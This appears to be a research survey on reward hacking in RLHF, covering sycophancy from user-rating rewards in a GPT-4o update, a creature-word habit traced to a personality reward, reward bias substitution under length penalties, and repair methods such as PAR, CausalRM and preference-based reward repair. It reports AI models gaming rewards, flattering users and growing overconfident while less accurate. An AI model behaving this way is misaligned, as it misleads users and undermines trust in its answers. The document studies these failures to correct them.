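In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explicitly argue that training shifts probability toward verbosity, deference and formatting because these are easier to generate than better reasoning. This is plausible, but it is part of a hypothesis, and they don't measure how hard either is to generate.

In the most relevant measurement, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*) trained Pythia models of three sizes with DPO and two related methods. Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the starting model, much as in the earlier curve, although these methods use no separate reward model. Policies that were free to move far often did best after only a quarter of the training data.

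Rafailov and colleagues then took answers from the DPO models and measured how much of the change in their log-probability, relative to the starting model, length alone could predict. Length predicted more for the one-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and more for policies held close to the starting model than for those that had moved further. They suggest that a model relies more on simple features when it has limited capacity or is held close to the starting model.

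This is what one would expect if easy features are learned before harder ones. However, DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons and not from its own samples, so "easy" here means easy to fit to the data, as it did for the WebGPT reward model, rather than likely to appear in the policy's answers. Length also wasn't the only problem, because a version of DPO with a length penalty still got worse when it moved too far from its starting model.

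The reward model's contribution is easier to demonstrate. Liu and colleagues edited a reward model to make it less sensitive to superficial features and used it to train two small language models. Both became less verbose and less sycophantic than when trained with the original reward model, at about the same judged quality. Excess reward for superficial features therefore explains some of the verbosity and sycophancy. Isolating the effect of ease would require keeping the reward for a feature fixed while varying how often the starting policy produces it. Shang and colleagues came close to this with their pairs of instructions, but their rewards were written rules rather than learned.

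### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

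A new reward can have this effect even if the old one stays accurate. Suppose that, compared with agreeing, correcting a user scores 1 point higher on the primary signal and 2 points lower on user ratings. If the ratings have 10% of the total weight, correcting scores higher overall by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. If they have 40%, agreeing scores higher by 0.2. Under OpenAI's explanation, the update made flattery the optimum because the combined reward rewarded flattery too highly. This explanation doesn't depend on how easily the model could flatter people. In Shapira and colleagues' theory, higher reward for agreeable answers is enough to increase sycophancy.

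This explanation is still OpenAI's own, and the company calls it an early assessment. It gives no figures for any of the rewards and doesn't report a training run without the ratings. Before release, the model's results on standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. The users' approval is consistent with the explanation, since a thumbs-up records the same kind of approval.

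### Goblins

The second case is much better documented. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional personality called "Nerdy", whose instructions asked for playful language. By GPT-5.4, Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". On average, the word therefore appeared about 78 times as often in Nerdy answers as in other answers.

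OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This comparison checks the reward directly, and the GPT-4o account has no such check. It shows the direction of the bias but not its size. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the reward came from human comparisons or from a model following written instructions, so this may not be RLHF in the strict sense.

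Creature words therefore earned too much reward, and they were probably also easy to produce. Adding a goblin takes one word, and a request for playful language presumably makes that word likelier even before training. Being "playful and wise", as the instructions demanded, is much harder. But OpenAI published neither the word's frequency before training nor the scores of good Nerdy answers without creatures, so we can't tell how much the excess reward and the ease each contributed. Unlike the coin in the corridor, a goblin doesn't have to lead the model away from the goal, since an otherwise excellent answer can mention one.

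The Nerdy reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, yet during training creature words rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. Neither explanation covers this rise, which OpenAI attributes to transfer. Transfer would be expected when different prompts share the same parameters, as overlapping outputs do in Shang and colleagues' theory.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which outputs from reinforcement learning become examples for later fine-tuning. Many examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained goblins and gremlins, and a search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality. The company later removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, and its coding version needed an explicit instruction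 to keep the goblins out. A habit that one model learned because the reward scored it too highly can therefore become easy for the next model, which learns it from examples before reinforcement learning begins.

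## Detecting and removing misleading signals in a learned reward

OpenAI responded to the goblins by removing the reward that favoured them. Removing a signal can also test what caused a behaviour. If the behaviour then disappears, the reward caused it. If the policy instead starts following another misleading feature, the problem is wider than that one signal.

That second outcome could occur because the policy is drawn to whatever is easiest to produce, or because the reward model overrates several features, so removing one leaves the others.

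### A penalty on length

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train a three-billion-parameter Llama model against a public reward model. They subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens in an answer and tried λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. They asked the trained models 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and had them state the probability that each answer was right. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

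| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the models also became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting for one misleading feature shifts the policy toward another.

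The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, mostly because accuracy fell. The fall accounts for 0.15 of the 0.19 increase, but its size is uncertain because the 95% interval for the final accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

It is also unclear how much length bias there was to remove. Without the penalty, training added only 12 tokens to the average answer, though a cap of 256 tokens may have limited the increase. The strongest penalty shortened answers to well below their original length. At λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens adds 2.7 points to the score, so if the reward model deducts less than that for the lost content, the shorter and worse answer scores higher overall. The penalty would then have changed the optimum, which would explain the result without any pull towards easy features. Scoring the longer, more accurate answers with the penalised reward would show whether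 this happened, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

A separate analysis suggested that a length penalty might also increase sycophancy. It covered 14,375 answers by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. In the training runs, however, the penalty did not significantly change how often models abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back.

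### Removed or only moved

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether the true reward changed and whether the average level of any other misleading feature changed.

| True reward | Other misleading features unchanged | Another misleading feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful removal | Contaminated success |
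| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They count the length penalty as harmful substitution. They also have a category for corrections whose outcome depends on the data used to fit them. For example, a correction might work when fitted to human judgements and fail when fitted to a language model's.

Developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a test can distinguish successful removal from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows every answer's true reward. The outcome also depends on what the starting policy tends to write, which the test set doesn't measure.

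A small example shows how this happens. Let the true reward be quality, and let the learned reward also pay for length and confidence. The correction removes a payment of w per unit of length. If these features follow a normal distribution in the starting model's answers, then at the KL-penalised optimum the correction changes the average of any feature by

−(w/β) × (that feature's covariance with length)

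The table applies this formula to four starting models, with w = 0.3 and β = 0.5.

| Covariance of length with quality | Covariance of length with confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | Successful removal |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| +0.5 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | Overcorrection |

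All four rows use the same reward model, correction and test set, so their test scores are identical. Confidence rises when the starting model's confident answers tend to be shorter, perhaps because caveats add length. This happens at the exact optimum, so it does not depend on a learner getting stuck during training. A policy that moves from one misleading feature to another is therefore not, by itself, evidence that policies are drawn to easy ones.

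Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a tester can identify the outcome by examining both trained policies' answers. This follows almost directly from the definitions. In practice, the tester needs some measure of true reward and a list of the misleading features, and can miss substitution that involves an unlisted feature.

They then re-tested a published correction that estimates how a reward model's scores vary with length and subtracts the trend. When they pooled answers to many prompts, the correction cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But a policy learns from differences between answers to the *same* prompt. When they compared answers that way, the four newest reward models favoured shorter answers to general prompts after the correction, and three had a stronger length preference than before. On school mathematics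 problems, all five favoured longer answers after the correction. For one reward model, the accuracy of the highest-scoring answers fell by 3.6 points.

Their survey of 30 papers on correcting reward biases found the same gap in the evidence:

- For five, the true reward fell in at least one setting. Two of these falls appeared only in the re-tests by Lamparth and colleagues, and one of those two methods still improved results on four of five reward models.
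- Twelve reported a gain in true reward from the trained policy but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution.
- The other thirteen did not measure the trained policy's true reward.

None of the studies measured the trained policy's confidence. Many of these methods may work, but the published results can't show that any of them removed a bias cleanly.

### Choosing a reward model before training

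Training a policy on every candidate reward model is expensive, so developers would like a test that predicts the result. The usual test is ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred answer highest. Shang and colleagues developed a version that ignores benign mistakes, in which the rejected answer scores below the policy's current average. If the average is 2 and the preferred answer scores 0.5, scoring the rejected answer at 1 is a benign mistake, but scoring it at 3 is not.

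They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, and used a separate reward model as the true reward. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But its rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4, and some correlations in the study were negative. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation in the rankings.

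They also tried giving less weight to comparisons between answers the policy was unlikely to write. The growth rule suggests this should help, but it made no consistent difference, so mistakes about improbable answers were probably not the main reason accuracy predicted so little.

Accuracy can be a better guide than this. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Wen, Lou and colleagues in which ordinary accuracy correlated at 0.61 with PPO results across ten reward models trained with different amounts of label noise. Those models presumably made similar kinds of mistakes at different rates, whereas the 13 public models may make different kinds of mistakes.

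### Flattening the top of the scale

One type of repair leaves the reward model alone and limits how much a very high score can earn. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a method called Preference as Reward, or PAR. It replaces the score r with

1 / (1 + e^(−(r − r_ref)))

where r_ref is the score of an answer from the starting model. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the probability that the reward model assigns to people preferring the new answer. Raising the lead over the starting model's answer from 0 to 2 increases the training reward from 0.50 to 0.88, but raising it from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.01.

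PAR is based on the assumption that the highest scores are the least reliable. It keeps any two answers to a prompt in the same order, so it doesn't remove any misleading signal.

Fu and colleagues used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, for one pass through the prompts. A language model judged the results against the starting model. The table includes three of the alternatives they tried: Minmax, which rescales scores to the range seen so far; WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models; and ODIN, which trains separate outputs for length and quality and uses only the quality score.

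| Training reward | Length-controlled win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 |
| Original score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |
| Minmax | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 3,672 |

In ODIN, removing the length component from the reward led to the longest answers of all. Something other than the length component that ODIN had separated out therefore contributed to the policy writing them.

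Minmax did nearly as well as PAR, although it only shifts and shrinks the rewards. Dividing all rewards by a constant has the same effect on the KL-penalised optimum as multiplying the penalty's strength, β, by that constant. Fu and colleagues also found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. Much of PAR's benefit may therefore come from optimising the reward less strongly.

Flattening the top does add some benefit, as the earlier example with a best, a mediocre and a worthless output shows. The reward model scores these at 1, 0.8 and 1.5. At β = 0.02, the fully trained policy gives the worthless output about 72,000 times as often as the best one. With PAR at the same β, it gives the worthless output about 78,000 times less often than the best one, but the mediocre output is now about 28 times as likely as the best.

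With PAR, lowering β to 0.005 makes the best output appear 1.6 times as often as the mediocre one, and the worthless output about 3% as often as the best. Without PAR, reaching the same ratio of best to mediocre requires a β of about 0.039, and the worthless output then appears about 33% as often as the best. So PAR protects against an answer with an extremely high false score, but it can make the problem worse when the false score is middling.

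Some of the failures that PAR prevented were not reward hacking. When the larger Gemma2-9B was trained on the original score with a second data set, its reward first rose while its win rate fell, and then its reward fell too. A policy that is exploiting its reward shouldn't lose reward, so this looks like unstable training. PPO relies on a second network to estimate future reward, which is harder when scores are very large. PAR made less difference under GRPO, which has no such network. PAR also did little to improve the best policy reached during training. Its main benefit was a longer period in which developers could safely stop training.

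### Separating causes from correlates

A standard reward model summarises each answer as a list of numbers and computes a score from them. CausalRM, from *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, splits this summary into two parts and computes the score from the first alone. A second scoring network is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, while the rest of the model is trained to prevent this. Two further terms in the training objective limit how much information each part carries and require the two together to reproduce the original summary.

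The method assumes that this process will separate causes from correlates, but its objective depends only on how well information predicts preferences. If longer answers usually win in the training data, length predicts preferences, and the objective provides no way to identify it as a false cause. The limit on information may remove a weak correlate, but it could just as easily remove a real cause that is hard to detect.

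CausalRM resisted a false cue deliberately planted in its training data. Yang and colleagues added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data, and to 30% of both in the test data. Compared with models trained on clean data, CausalRM lost 1.7 points of accuracy, while the standard reward model lost 11.4. InfoRM, an earlier method that limits information but lacks CausalRM's second part, lost 4.0, so the limit alone might account for much of the protection.

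The effect on a policy is the more important test. Yang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model with PPO and checked its final answers, which gives a true reward that no judge can bias.

| Reward model | Reward model's accuracy | Policy's accuracy, familiar problems | Policy's accuracy, unfamiliar problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 66.9% | 80.0% |
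| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

CausalRM gave the best policy, though only slightly better than GoalRM, which learns its summaries by contrasting good and bad answers. InfoRM ranked answers almost as accurately as the standard reward model, but its policy did far worse. During training, InfoRM's predicted reward diverged sharply from the policy's real accuracy.

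Yang and colleagues also grouped answers by length and report that CausalRM's average score hardly varied between groups, with a standard deviation of 0.03. But they measured this on a fixed set of answers, so it can't show whether training shifted the policy toward some other feature.

### Using preferences to repair a written reward

The usual worry is that learned rewards inherit the problems of written ones. The method that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used to correct written rewards, called preference-based reward repair, reverses that relationship:

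repaired reward = written reward + correction

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current repaired reward, and a rater compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. The correction must then fit the rater's preferences under two restrictions that fade over time. The first is that it should stay near zero where the written reward already agrees with the rater. The second is that, where they disagree, it should lower the reward for the worse behaviour rather than raise it for the better one.

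These restrictions suit a reward that is mostly right but overrates a few options. Suppose an agent must choose one of 100 doors. The written reward wrongly ranks a bad door first and the best door second, and the reference policy always picks a decent one. A single comparison shows that the bad door is worse than the decent one. Lowering the bad door's reward leaves the best door ranked first, so the next policy chooses it. Comparing random pairs would take 50 comparisons on average just to include the bad door.

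When preferences favour the reference policy, an ordinary fit to them can produce a misleading reward. In a small gardening task, the reference policy watered only some of the tomatoes. Without the two restrictions, the correction added reward for watering those tomatoes, and the new policy watered them and ignored the rest. Lowering the reward for bad behaviour avoids adding a new incentive to stay close to the reference policy.

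Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested reward repair on that task and on traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks from the benchmark by Pan and colleagues. In the glucose task, they swapped the original true and proxy rewards, so that the true reward measures the patient's health and the proxy measures the cost of treatment. They first ran each method three times and later extended this to nine. Reward repair significantly beat every alternative at some point during training in every task except traffic. After the first round of comparisons, no alternative significantly beat reward repair in any task.

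The method also worked with written rewards that undervalued good behaviour, though it needed more comparisons in the gardening task. With a random network in place of the written reward, it failed to reach near-optimal performance in that task. The written reward can therefore be badly flawed, but it has to contain some information about the task.

The simulated raters made a few random errors. Doubling the randomness made the results worse; a pair labelled correctly 90% of the time would then be labelled correctly only 75% of the time. Systematic errors like those that produced passive agents in Montezuma's Revenge would probably do more damage, because the correction would learn them.

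New policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards did well in the three benchmark tasks, unlike many policies in the frozen-reward experiments on Atari. However, performance in the glucose task declined with much longer training. The repaired reward still contained a flaw that the original, shorter training hadn't exposed.

Repeated comparisons help here because, like the fresh labels in Atari, they cover what the policy does now. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, try to get this benefit without new labels. They feed the policy's internal activations into the reward model and keep updating part of that model on pairs of answers, treating the answer it scores highest as better than the one it scores lowest. This raised win rates on general prompts by 5.2% to 8.0%, or 2.9% to 6.1% after controlling for length. But the method assumes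 the reward model ranks these two answers correctly. If a misleading answer scores highest, the update will reinforce the mistake.

### Why a learned reward has no shaping theorem

None of these repairs has a guarantee comparable to the one for potential-based shaping. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come closest. They prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, the best policy under the repaired reward is at least as good as the reference policy. The theorem assumes that preferences are error-free and reflect how far each action falls short of the best one, and that the comparisons cover everything either policy might do. Even then, a much better policy could exist. In one of their examples, the method beats the reference policy after one comparison but never finds the best option, because the written reward is already consistent with every later comparison.

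The shaping theorem requires the added reward to have a particular form. For a language model that writes one complete answer, the path has a single step, from the prompt to the end. If the potential is zero at the end, the shaping reward is minus the potential of the prompt. Every answer to that prompt gets the same addition, so none gains an advantage.

A reward model's error would therefore be harmless if it depended only on the prompt. This would be the only kind of error left under the ideal conditions described earlier, in which comparisons determine the reward up to an added constant. Real reward models don't meet these conditions, and their errors vary between answers to the same prompt. A bonus for length, confidence or agreement favours some answers over others, which potential-based shaping cannot do.

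A designer can check the form of a shaping term before training begins. Checking a reward model's error in the same way would require the true reward for many answers to each prompt, including answers that only the trained policy will write. (PAR shares the name "reward shaping" but isn't potential-based, because it changes the gaps between answers to the same prompt.)

Corrections for a single feature have the same problem. Subtracting 0.08 points per token cancels a length bias only if the reward model inflates the score by 0.08 points for every token. Otherwise the correction leaves some of the old bias or adds a new one in favour of short answers.
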